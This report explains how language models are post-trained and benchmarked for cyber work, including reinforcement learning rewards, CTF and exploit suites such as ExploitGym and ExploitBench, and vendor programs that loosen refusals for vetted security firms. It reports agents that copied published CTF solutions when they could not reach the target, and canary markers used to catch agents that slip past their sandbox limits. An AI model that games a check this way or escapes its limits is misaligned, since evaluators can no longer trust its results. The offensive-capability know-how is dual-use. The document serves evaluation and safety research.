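# Post-training language models for cyber tasks: how tests, rewards and risk ratings shape offensive capability

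## From pretrained model to security agent

Post-training for cyber tasks means further training a language model that has already learned to predict text on computer security work, such as finding flaws in software, showing that a flaw is real, or breaking into practice systems. AI developers routinely do some of this when building general models. Some also sell cyber-tuned variants, which are general models trained further to do more security tasks, refuse fewer, or both. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI introduced one such variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for vetted security firms and researchers.

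### The stages of training

In pretraining, the developer has a model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of material, and adjusts it so that the token that really came next becomes more likely. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained the larger of its two newest models on 30 trillion tokens, 27 trillion of them in a text-only stage that drew on web pages, books, academic papers and code (*MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). The resulting model can continue almost any document. Given the first half of a guide to setting up a firewall, it will write a plausible second half. Given a program with a missing safety check, it may continue as a careful reviewer would or as the careless programmer would, since its training text contains plenty of both. So a pretrained model contains a good deal of security knowledge, but it is much less dependable at applying that knowledge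 on request, or over a fifty-step job in which each command depends on the result of the last.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce chosen examples. For example, a company that wants help with alerts from its intrusion-detection system could collect a few thousand old alerts, each with the note an experienced analyst wrote about it ("false alarm, caused by the nightly backup"), and train the model to produce the note when given the alert. The training works the same way as pretraining but uses much narrower and better data. NVIDIA's developer guide *Mastering Agentic Techniques* recommends this stage for a model that rarely follows the expected format or picks the right kind of tool.

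Expert examples only cover situations that experts get into, so a model working alone can take a wrong turn and have nothing to copy. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), which describes training an agent to work on Linux computers, gives this as a reason for adding a second stage, in which the agent learns from its own attempts.

That second stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program checks the result and issues a reward (a number for that one attempt), and the training software then adjusts the model to make the behaviour that led to high rewards more likely. Developers only need to write a check, not a perfect solution. *Minerva* (2026) applies this method to a harmless task, training models to read threat intelligence (information about what attackers have been doing) and attach the correct standard labels. The checking program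 extracts the final answer from the model's reply and compares it with the known correct answer. It requires an exact match for single labels and gives partial credit where labels come in levels, as techniques and sub-techniques do.

*Minerva* and *MiMo-V2.6* both use a method called group relative policy optimization, and its core is simple arithmetic. The model makes several attempts at the same task. If attempt *i* earns reward *R<sub>i</sub>* and the average for the group is *R̄*, then the attempt's "advantage" is

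*A<sub>i</sub>* = *R<sub>i</sub>* − *R̄*

An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, and some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Xiaomi used groups of 16. If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task. Xiaomi's software filters out these groups.

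A yes-or-no reward therefore helps only a model that already succeeds now and then. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a deliberately artificial task, in which a model had to produce one particular line from a film. A model that initially produced the line about 3.5% of the time learned the task, after some 40 training steps without visible progress. Another, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it, but it was also much smaller, so these percentages are not a general threshold. The researchers then replaced the yes-or-no reward with one that measured how close each attempt came, and found that a sufficiently informative reward can teach behaviour that the model almost never produced beforehand. The experiment did not involve computer intrusion, but on any task, a model that almost never succeeds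 will almost never receive a yes-or-no reward to learn from.

Training for security work usually involves an agent, which combines a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a budget. The harness runs the commands that the model writes and returns the output. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. In Xiaomi's run, every training step used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 trajectories averaging more than 100,000 tokens. The reinforcement learning for the larger model cost $2.6 million. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the tasks and coding 68%.

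Refusal training teaches a model to decline some requests, again through examples and rewards. The model should help a school's IT officer who asks for the warning signs of a fraudulent email so that she can teach the staff to spot them, but it should decline if a stranger asks for a message that will trick the same staff into giving up their passwords. A harder case is a tester hired by a company to send its employees simulated fraudulent emails, because the tester's request may be word for word the same as the stranger's.

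### Vulnerabilities, exploits and flags

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use on purpose or set off by accident. NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weaknesses in procedures and internal controls. An exploit is working code or input that uses a software flaw to do something the system should forbid. For example, a photo viewer that mishandles malformed pictures has a vulnerability, and a picture that uses this flaw to make the viewer run someone else's program is an exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about, so no fix exists. NIST's *zero day attack* entry also covers previously unknown flaws in hardware and firmware.

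Privilege escalation means going from limited access to greater access. The CyberWire's *privilege escalation attack* entry lists bugs, oversights and misconfigurations as weaknesses that can allow it. On a Linux machine, the usual goal is "root", the administrator's account, which controls everything. In a capture the flag (CTF) security contest, the organizers hide a string of characters, the flag, where only someone who has broken into the system can read it. Contestants submit the flag to prove they broke in.

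Cyber tasks are unusually well suited to automatic grading. A program can check whether a submitted flag matches the real one, whether an agent has obtained root (the main reward in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*), or whether an input makes a program crash. Few professions have such definite tests of success, and no comparable program can decide, for example, whether a legal opinion is sound.

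The check still needs careful design. Xiaomi trains its agents to reproduce known bugs. The agent receives a program and a description of a bug, and must construct an input that triggers it. The tasks come from OSS-Fuzz, a testing service for open-source software that has accumulated tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. But inputs may be able to crash a large program in dozens of ways, most of them unrelated to the described bug. Xiaomi's checker therefore accepts an input only if the crash matches the original bug report in both type and location.

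Its researchers rejected two alternatives. One was to require that the input crash the old version of the program but not the repaired one. The checker would then reject correct answers if the repair was incomplete, and unrelated changes between the two versions could change the result. The other was to use a language model as a judge, but such judges' verdicts on the same input varied between runs. An occasional wrong verdict slightly distorts the score in a test, but in training it teaches the model the wrong thing every time the task comes up.

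### Reward, score and risk rating

People often confuse rewards, scores and risk ratings. A reward is given for one attempt during training and is used to update the model. A score is a model's result on a task suite, a set of tasks with an environment and an automatic grader, and is measured without changing the model. A risk rating is the level of danger that a developer assigns to a model under its safety framework, and it determines what the developer may do with the model.

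Reward and score are easy to confuse because the same grader can produce both. NVIDIA calls tests and training environments "two sides of the same system" and tells developers to keep a fixed set of test tasks that the model never trains on. Otherwise, a high score may show only that the model has practised those tasks.

At OpenAI, people decide what risk rating a model's test results justify. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), automated tests have "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that suggest a model may have become dangerous. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence, including how far the tests can be trusted, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for instance, OpenAI announced that, based on test results and expert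 assessments, it could not rule out Critical capability, the higher of its two levels (the lower is High), in a coming model named Astra. This conclusion expresses the company's uncertainty and does not correspond to any particular percentage score on a set of tasks.

### Can it, and will it?

A score also reflects both whether the model can do a task (capability) and whether it will (willingness). Most graders count a refusal as a failure, so their scores equal the share of tasks attempted multiplied by the success rate on those attempts. The figures below are hypothetical and assume a suite of 100 tasks.

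| Model | Refused | Attempted | Solved | Success rate when attempting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 30% |
| Variant A: refuses less, same skill | 4 | 96 | 48 | 50% | 48% |
| Variant B: refuses as before, more skill | 40 | 60 | 48 | 80% | 48% |

Variants A and B have the same score, so a developer who published only the scores could describe either one as a large advance over the original, though variant A has learned nothing about security. In practice, the success rate can also mislead, because refusals are probably not spread evenly across a suite. If the original model refused mostly hard tasks, a variant that attempts them will have a lower success rate even if it has lost no skill.

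One remedy is to remove refusals from the test. OpenAI commits to measuring dangerous capability with a version of the model that almost never refuses, creating a separate variant if necessary, and to running it in the best available harness. The reasoning is that a determined attacker may find a way around refusals, so the rating should reflect what the model can do without them. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since someone may later build a better harness.

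A request may also be blocked for reasons unrelated to the model's own training. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses, alongside its model Claude Fable 5. They sort cyber requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign uses such as fixing a known flaw. Anthropic sets the boundary cautiously, so the classifiers also block a large fraction of low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones.

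Because the classifiers sit outside the model, a developer can loosen them for one customer without changing the model. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) does this for security professionals whose identity and work the company has checked. OpenAI sells two kinds of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outer screening from a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to improve at specialized tasks and to refuse fewer of the riskier ones. Customers on either plan would notice that the product does more, but only Daybreak Red changes the model itself, combining variants A and B of the table.

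### What dual-use means here

Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they serve both harmful and legitimate ends, but in security the two overlap unusually closely. Finding a flaw, proving that it matters and attacking through it require largely the same skill. A maintainer with hundreds of unread bug reports wants evidence before dropping other work. The best evidence is an input that triggers the flaw or, if its seriousness is in dispute, a working exploit, and an attacker wants the same two things. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques.

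Anthropic places exploit development, privilege escalation and penetration testing (hired break-ins) in its high-risk dual-use category, and distinguishes legitimate from harmful work by who is doing it and under what authorization. In professional work, the authorized scope is the set of systems and actions that the client has permitted. A grader that checks for a flag or a crash does not check whether the model stayed within that scope unless someone adds that test.

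"Largely the same" leaves room for differences of degree. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that the larger Xiaomi model scores 94.0% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, but only 17.8% on ExploitGym, which asks for exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, write that Claude Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but that Anthropic worried most about its ability to turn them into components of an attack and combine those into a complete one. The later steps are evidently harder, and a model can be very good at the first step but weak at the last. Only experiments can settle how far practice on the first step improves performance on the last.

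It is also hard to tell from Xiaomi's figures where such skill comes from. The company's new model scored 94.0% on CyberGym, up from 40.0% for its previous large model, but cyber tasks made up only 4% of the training mix. The score on DeepSWE, a suite of long programming jobs, rose by about as much, from 19.0% to 71.9%. The two models are also a generation apart and differ in far more than their security training. Security skill may even arise without training on security tasks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a second-hand account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not train that model on such tasks, and its abilities arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

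If that is right, general training can take a model a long way by itself. Specialized training might then do little more than make occasional successes reliable, as the arithmetic of yes-or-no rewards would suggest, or it might teach techniques that the general model never produces. Some of the apparent gain in skill could also come from the model refusing less often. The question is therefore what tuning on cyber tasks adds to general training.

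## What cyber test suites measure, and how they are graded

Developers measure what cyber training adds by comparing a model's scores before and after it, and those scores depend heavily on the test. Tests range from written exams to simulated company networks, and the realistic ones generally cost more to run and are harder to grade.

### Knowledge questions

Knowledge tests are multiple-choice exams on topics such as cryptography and network security. A script grades them by comparing the model's answers with a key. SecEval has over 2,000 questions and CyberMetric about 10,000. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, used the cyber questions from WMDP, an exam that serves as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge. These exams are quick and inexpensive to run, but the model never has to run a command or recover from a mistake.

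*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tests models with both knowledge exams and practical exercises. Leading models scored about 70% on the exams but only 20–40% in attack-and-defence contests, where each team protects its own services while trying to break into its opponents', and 22% on robotics challenges. The researchers concluded that security knowledge does not translate into the ability to attack or defend.

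The size of the gap means little, because a model can guess some multiple-choice answers correctly but can hardly break into a robot by guessing. The direction of the gap is more convincing, because pretrained models also know more than they can reliably apply. A poor exam result can show that a model lacks something it needs, but a good result is weak evidence that it can carry out an attack.

### Capture-the-flag suites

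In a CTF suite, the agent receives a command line, a short description, and some files or the address of a practice server. It succeeds if it submits the right flag. InterCode-CTF took 100 tasks from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. NYU CTF has 200 tasks, and Cybench has 40 from professional-level contests. Cybench also splits its tasks into optional subtasks so that testers can see how far an agent got.

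Most of these tasks are small, and each was designed to be solvable. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists their lack of realism, limited complexity and poor treatment of defensive monitoring as reasons the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, moved on to larger simulations. Checking only the flag also does not show how the agent got it.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) examined whether agents get flags by attacking the target. The researchers ran six models on 240 challenges from four suites, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench, for 1,435 attempts in total. Two language models from different companies searched the trajectories for the first step that really attacked the target, and the researchers' software located where the flag first appeared. If the attack came first, the flag counted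 as the product of an executed attack. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts of a genuine attack and 86.7% of the verdicts that a flag had come from the target without one.

The agents recovered 1,056 flags:

| How the agent got the flag | Share |
|---|---|
| Executed an attack on the target | 72.9% |
| Worked out the answer in its reasoning, as human reviewers confirmed | 10.9% |
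| Neither | 16.2% |

Most of the flags in the last row (151 cases) were exposed in the practice environment, which is a fault in the task. Only 17 came from the model's memory or an outside source. In one of those, the agent could not download the program it was meant to analyse, but it said the challenge was well known and produced the flag. In another, the agent could not connect to the target, so it found the organizers' published solution and copied the flag.

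Counting only executed attacks lowered the six models' scores by 17.4–22.6% and changed their ranking. This count is too strict because it also excludes answers that the models worked out legitimately. But even on a more generous count, about one flag in six does not show skill at attacking.

The share of flags with no support varied far more between suites than between models. It was 8.6% on CTFTiny, a lightweight suite, and 31.0% on Cybench. Unsupported flags should therefore distort a comparison of two versions of one model on the same suite less than a comparison across suites. This would no longer hold if one version had learned the shortcuts in training, which could happen because, as Milner and colleagues point out, a flag check alone lets trajectories containing shortcuts into the training data.

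Leaked solutions are a related problem, because contest organizers and players publish their answers. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a 2026 study in which agents scored 14.4% on NYU CTF and 6.3% on live competition challenges. The live challenges may have been harder, so leaks may not explain the whole gap. The stronger evidence is that web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions.

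An answer can also leak from one attempt to the next. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a RAND study by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), reports that one model saved time and money by building on another model's half-finished break-in. Testers who don't reset the target between attempts may credit the second model with the first one's work.

### From a known flaw to a working exploit

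*CyberGym* (2025) uses 1,507 flaws that people found in 188 real software projects instead of puzzles. The agent receives a description of the flaw and the code as it was before the fix, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The usual sign of success is a crash. The suite does not measure what an attacker would still have to do after that, which is most of the work.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym stops. It gives the agent the triggering input, a description, the source code and the compiled program, but normally not the fix. The agent must turn the input into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. Of the 898 tasks, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve V8 (the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser) and 193 involve the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

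Grading has two stages. First, the agent must capture a flag that only unauthorized code can read. The flag is freshly generated, so the agent cannot remember it from training. An AI judge then reads the trajectory to check that the agent used the assigned flaw. This second check lowers the counts substantially. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but only 157 through the assigned flaw, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but only 120 through the assigned flaw. In the other cases, the agents had typically found and used a different flaw. That flaw would be just as useful to an attacker, so the lower figures understate what the agents achieved, but they are the right ones for a maintainer who wants to know how serious one particular flaw is.

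The researchers tested two judges on 58 trajectories that human experts had labelled. The judge built on GPT-5.5 made no mistakes, while the one built on Claude made two, both times accepting an exploit of the wrong flaw. The Mythos Preview runs used only the Claude judge, so Mythos Preview's total may be slightly too high.

The headline results also come from programs with standard protections, such as memory address randomization, switched off. When Wang and colleagues switched the protections on for the tasks that agents had solved, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45. The suite leaves out Windows and phones, and it gives no credit for a nearly finished exploit. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

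Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, designed their suite to measure the progress that a pass-or-fail result hides. It covers 41 flaws in V8 and keeps the normal protections on. The agent receives a description and the fix, which shows where the flaw was, but no triggering input. It can earn 16 separate achievements in five tiers:

| Tier | What the agent has shown |
|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the faulty code |
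| 4 | Its input triggers the flaw |
| 3 | It controls memory inside V8's protective sandbox |
| 2 | It can get at memory outside the sandbox |
| 1 | It controls what the program does next, up to running its own code |

Automated checks grade every tier. To test whether an agent can read memory, for example, the grader puts a random number in memory and checks whether the agent's code returns it. The code must pass three rounds, each with a different random number, so an agent cannot pass by making up a number or reusing one it saw earlier. An exploit that works only some of the time may therefore get no credit. Testing any program other than V8 would require redesigning the checks for the highest tier.

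Lee and Brumley criticize ExploitGym for reducing exploitation to a yes-or-no outcome decided by an AI judge. Their criticism of the judge is somewhat unfair, since a program verifies the flag first and the judge mainly decides which flaw the agent used. But they are right about the yes-or-no outcome, because a model that fails at the last step gets the same result as one that never triggers the flaw.

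### Finding unknown flaws

Agents working on CyberGym tasks sometimes triggered a different flaw from the one they were supposed to reproduce, and the suite's creators later used agents to look for zero-days. A grader that accepts only the intended flaw cannot credit such a find. Accepting any crash instead leads to the problems that *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities* (Brumley, 2026) describes. Brumley is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd.

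His main objection is that real programs contain several flaws. An agent that earns the same reward for every crash can keep triggering the easiest one and never learn to look for the rest. Telling the agent which flaw to find prevents this, but also removes much of the searching. Designers also can't simply build programs with a single flaw. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, an automated hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, half of the hand-made programs contained flaws that the designers didn't know about, according to Brumley, whose team won.

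Brumley instead asks the agent to find all the flaws in a program, without disclosing how many there are. Suppose a program has five known flaws and an agent submits ten inputs. Six crash the program, four of them through the same known flaw and two through a single, previously unknown flaw. A crash counter would record six successes. Brumley's grader would record two discoveries, add the new flaw to the reference list, and give the agent a recall (the share of all listed flaws that it found) of two out of six. It would also mark the agent down for the four inputs that caused no crash. This method works only if the grader can tell when two crashes have the same cause. Brumley's software compares the chains of function calls that led to each crash, which provides useful evidence of a shared cause but not proof.

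A crash is also a poor guide to how serious a flaw is, because it shows that something went wrong but not that an attacker could gain control. Some dangerous flaws hardly ever cause crashes. Lee and Brumley found that their crash checks often missed flaws in the part of V8 that translates JavaScript into machine code, because these flaws usually produce wrong instructions without any visible failure.

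Brumley has a commercial interest in better graders, since he supplies some companies with up to 10,000 training environments a month. But the argument doesn't depend on his word, because the reward problem follows from how reinforcement learning works, and ExploitGym's unintended solutions show how often agents find flaws that a task's designers didn't assign.

*FrontierCyber*, from the outside evaluator Irregular, tests discovery and exploitation together. Agents attack real phones, routers, databases and software services that have their normal defences, without planted flaws or hints about where to look. Each challenge defines an environment (the system under attack), an objective (a concrete result, such as reading the contacts on a phone) and a configuration (the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget). The agent proves it succeeded by reading a hidden value that becomes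 readable only when it reaches the objective.

Because nobody knows the solutions in advance, Irregular has to predict how hard each challenge is. It does this before any model runs and sorts the challenges into four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It considers properties such as how complex the system is, how closely experts have already examined it, how strong its defences are, what access the agent starts with and how many flaws an attack would probably have to combine. For a challenge that begins with an unprivileged app on a phone, for example, Irregular starts from the difficulty of attacking the app's software, then adjusts for the device and the objective.

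After the runs, Irregular compares the predictions with what the models achieved, including partial progress. To detect partial progress, it leaves markers in places the agent should not be able to see. One marker is an app with a distinctive name, installed on a phone where the agent controls only the web browser. A browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably found a way past its limits.

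The bands are educated guesses, and the later correction cannot fully fix them. A challenge that every model fails may be extremely hard or may have no solution. Irregular therefore judges a model by its results across the whole suite. The difficulty also changes as vendors fix flaws and researchers publish techniques, so Irregular compares models only if they ran on the same version of the suite at the same time. Its announcement reports new flaws in several real systems but gives no scores for individual models.

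### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a practice network of several connected computers. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The agent starts with access to the network, and its score is the number of steps it completes. The range tests whether the agent can keep a long operation going and use what it learned on one machine to get into the next.

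Models that pass single tasks often cannot carry out whole operations. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which tests such operations, reports that models can do well at writing code or analysing a network and still fail when they have to put such tasks in order or repair their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk, although tests that miss these failures would more naturally overestimate it. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a difficulty scale for complete attacks that keeps the scores for different abilities separate, so that one very hard stage remains visible.

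Step counts can overstate progress on The Last Ones because later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge. An agent that completes 16 steps has done much less than half the work. A range's theme can also mislead. An early version of Mythos Preview failed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the result doesn't measure its ability to attack industrial equipment.

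The most important omission is defenders. In The Last Ones, nobody monitors the network or shuts the agent out, and the agent is not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI therefore limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker can already access. CAIBench's attack-and-defence contests include opponents, but they use a handful of practice services that are much simpler than a company network.

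### Attempts, budgets and harnesses

The same model can get very different scores on the same tasks depending on how many attempts it has. A pass@k score counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same, independent chance *p* of success, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts is 1 − 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 57%. A developer could truthfully report either 10% or 57% for the same model. In training, a group of 16 attempts at such a task would contain at least one success about 81% of the time, so the task would usually give the model something to learn from.

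The formula applies to a single task and can greatly overestimate success when applied to a suite's average. If a model always solves 10 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 90, its average is also 10%, but it will still solve only 10% of the tasks after eight attempts at each. The success rate over repeated attempts matters for someone testing exploits on a private copy of a program, who can retry as often as they like. On a monitored network, the first failure may give the attacker away, so the single-attempt rate matters more.

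Evaluators also differ in what they limit:

| Test | Limit on each attempt | How attempts count |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym, main results | 2 hours | One attempt |
| ExploitBench | 300 turns | Achievements from three runs, combined |
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | 15 minutes | At least one success in ten |
| Milner and colleagues | $3 of model use | One attempt |
| AISI's suite of short tasks | 2.5 million tokens | Average success rate |
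| The Last Ones | 100 million tokens | Average steps and full completions |

A turn is one round in which the model thinks and uses a tool. Lee and Brumley prefer to limit turns because a time limit penalizes models on slow servers and a cost limit penalizes expensive ones. But a turn limit doesn't equalize effort either, because the amount of text per turn varied about threefold between the models they tested. They also combine the results of three runs, which is generous because a model gets credit for achievements from different runs even if it never earned them together in one.

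The token budget matters more for cyber tasks than for many others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models with a wide range of budgets and found that, on a suite of 71 CTF tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a suite of programming tasks, nearly doubling the usual budget raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points.

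Stronger models tend to make better use of extra budget, so a tight limit can hide the difference between two models. When Wang and colleagues extended their time limit to six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well beyond the second hour. A tuned model that has learned to persist might likewise look no better than the original in a short test.

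The harness can matter as much as the budget. In one version of ExploitBench, the harness sent the agent reminders, such as to continue when it stopped early. The reminders helped GPT-5.5 reach the third tier on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on only 8 instead of 16, partly because more of its runs ended in technical errors. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that matching the harness to the model could improve results in attack-and-defence contests by up to 2.6 times.

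Agents also give up too soon. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) tested a Xiaomi model on about half of the tasks in ExploitBench, chosen because Mythos Preview had solved them. The model earned 32.4% of the possible achievements when the run ended as soon as the agent stopped. The same model, with the same limit of 2,000 turns, earned 67.0% in a harness that kept it working and managed its notes better. A difference this large could be mistaken for the effect of a successful training run, so comparing a tuned model with the original is informative only if both had the same harness, budget and number of attempts.

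### Which suites still separate the strongest models

A suite is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it, as they now do with AISI's suite of short tasks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens because without it the models succeed too often for the institute to calculate how long a task they can handle. Sperisen and colleagues found that an ordinary commercial agent solved each of their CTF challenges in under an hour, including some that most people working with AI chatbots had failed to solve in 2025.

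Other well-known suites are nearing their maximum scores. Xiaomi's 94.0% on CyberGym leaves little room for improvement. On The Last Ones, the leading US models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps by August 2026, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, so the range still separates the leading US models from the best open-weight models, but it is much less useful for ranking the leaders. It is harder to tell how close Cybench is to its maximum. The typical model in the study by Milner and colleagues recovered only 36% of its flags, but the study set a tight cost limit and included at least one target that the agent could not reach.

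ExploitGym has the most visible room for higher scores. Xiaomi's model scored 17.8%, and all the agents in the original study together solved 239 of the 898 tasks. Kernel tasks and tasks with protections enabled should best distinguish the strongest models, because only two models in that study solved more than one kernel task. An unknown number of tasks are impossible, so scores could level off well below 100% while models continue to improve.

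ExploitBench's upper tiers still separate the leading models, though perhaps not for much longer. The paper reports that Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws and that GPT-5.5 did so on none in the main test. In his later talk, Brumley put Mythos Preview at 30 flaws and GPT-5.5 at 68%. No published record of matching runs explains the difference, though a change in budget or harness could account for much of it. FrontierCyber should also separate the leading models, since Irregular can add harder systems as the models improve, but outsiders cannot check this until Irregular publishes scores.

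None of these suites pits an agent against a team of defenders who notice it and respond. Sperisen and colleagues argue that useful tests will now need such defenders, even though these tests are expensive and their results depend on the defenders' skill. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges.

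## Open experiments that train models on security tasks

The most direct evidence of what cyber training adds comes from experiments in which academic and company researchers trained an open-weight model and compared it with the original. Anyone can download and change an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most of the models in these experiments are small, with between 3 billion and 35 billion parameters (written 3B and 35B).

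### Imitating successful attempts

The simplest method is to let a strong "teacher" model attempt many tasks, keep the successful trajectories, and fine-tune a weaker "student" on them. This requires a large stock of runnable tasks. Old CTF challenges are plentiful, but each needs its own server, libraries and files, which can take an expert an hour to set up. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the setup files. They packaged 658 challenges from pwn.college, a teaching archive at Arizona State University, and 650 of them passed automatic checks in all three trials.

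Two teachers, DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder, solved 274 of the challenges and produced 1,006 successful trajectories. The researchers kept no more than two per challenge, so that easy challenges would not dominate, and discarded overlong ones. That left 486, which is a very small training set. They used it to fine-tune Qwen3 models of three sizes, with these results before and after:

| Model | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF (192 tasks) | Cybench (40 tasks) | All tasks |
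|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 41.8% → 53.8% | 1.6% → 4.2% | 5.0% → 10.0% | 13.3% → 18.9% |
| 14B | 60.4% → 71.4% | 2.6% → 5.7% | 12.5% → 17.5% | 20.1% → 25.7% |
| 32B | 65.9% → 83.5% | 4.7% → 10.4% | 5.0% → 17.5% | 22.0% → 31.9% |

The 32B model had the largest overall gain, 9.9 percentage points, reaching a final score of 31.9%. The conference abstract of *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* reports the same final score but a gain of 11.6 points, while the paper's results support only 9.9. The 9.9-point gain is equivalent to about 32 more solved tasks, half of them from InterCode-CTF, the high-school suite. The trained model still failed about nine in ten of the university-level tasks in NYU CTF.

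Zhuo and colleagues also varied how they collected the trajectories. Giving the models CTF players' published solutions as hints, with the flags removed, raised the average number of challenges solved across six models from 168 to 217. They also tried changing details of the environment, such as file locations, between attempts. With four attempts per challenge, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 217 challenges in these varied environments and 156 in fixed ones. Both results measure how many training examples a teacher can produce, rather than how well the student performs after training. The researchers also report that using more than one teacher widened the range of solved tasks and improved performance.

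Hints may have a drawback that the researchers did not measure in this experiment. They deleted the hints before training, so the student learned from the teacher's good choices without seeing the hints behind them. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* tested a similar situation in privilege escalation. One set of 2,000 trajectories came from a teacher that could see a reference solution, and another came from the same teacher without it. The student trained on the unaided attempts succeeded in 73.2% of validation runs, compared with 65.2% for the other student. When the researchers removed the teacher's written reasoning from the unaided attempts, the figure fell to 56.4%. The student apparently benefited from seeing how the unaided teacher explored and recovered from mistakes.

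Because CTF challenges are artificial, *CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026) made training tasks by planting flaws in real open-source programs. It accepted a flaw only if the program still passed its own tests and some input triggered the flaw in the altered version but not in the original. Of 16,172 attempts, 1,034 met these conditions. The student model's task was defensive, to repair the flaw. Fine-tuning a 31B model on successful repairs by GPT-5.4-mini raised its score on SEC-bench, a suite of 150 flaws from real projects, from 58.0% to 72.7%, compared with the teacher's 74.0%. Fine-tuning the 31B model on its own successful repairs instead raised its score to 64.7%, so imitation can help even without a stronger teacher.

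Imitation can also make a model worse. Lbath and colleagues fine-tuned a 12B model on training sets of different sizes. It scored 8.7% before fine-tuning, 3.6% with 220 trajectories, 12.1% with 440 and 16.0% with all 880. They conclude that a training set too small to teach the model how to work through a task is worse than no fine-tuning.

### How group-relative policy optimization works

For reinforcement learning, most of the open experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The full version takes an attempt's reward minus the group average and divides it by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the group's rewards are:

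*A<sub>i</sub>* = (*R<sub>i</sub>* − *R̄*) / *σ<sub>R</sub>*

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice, earning 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing.

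| Successes in 8 attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
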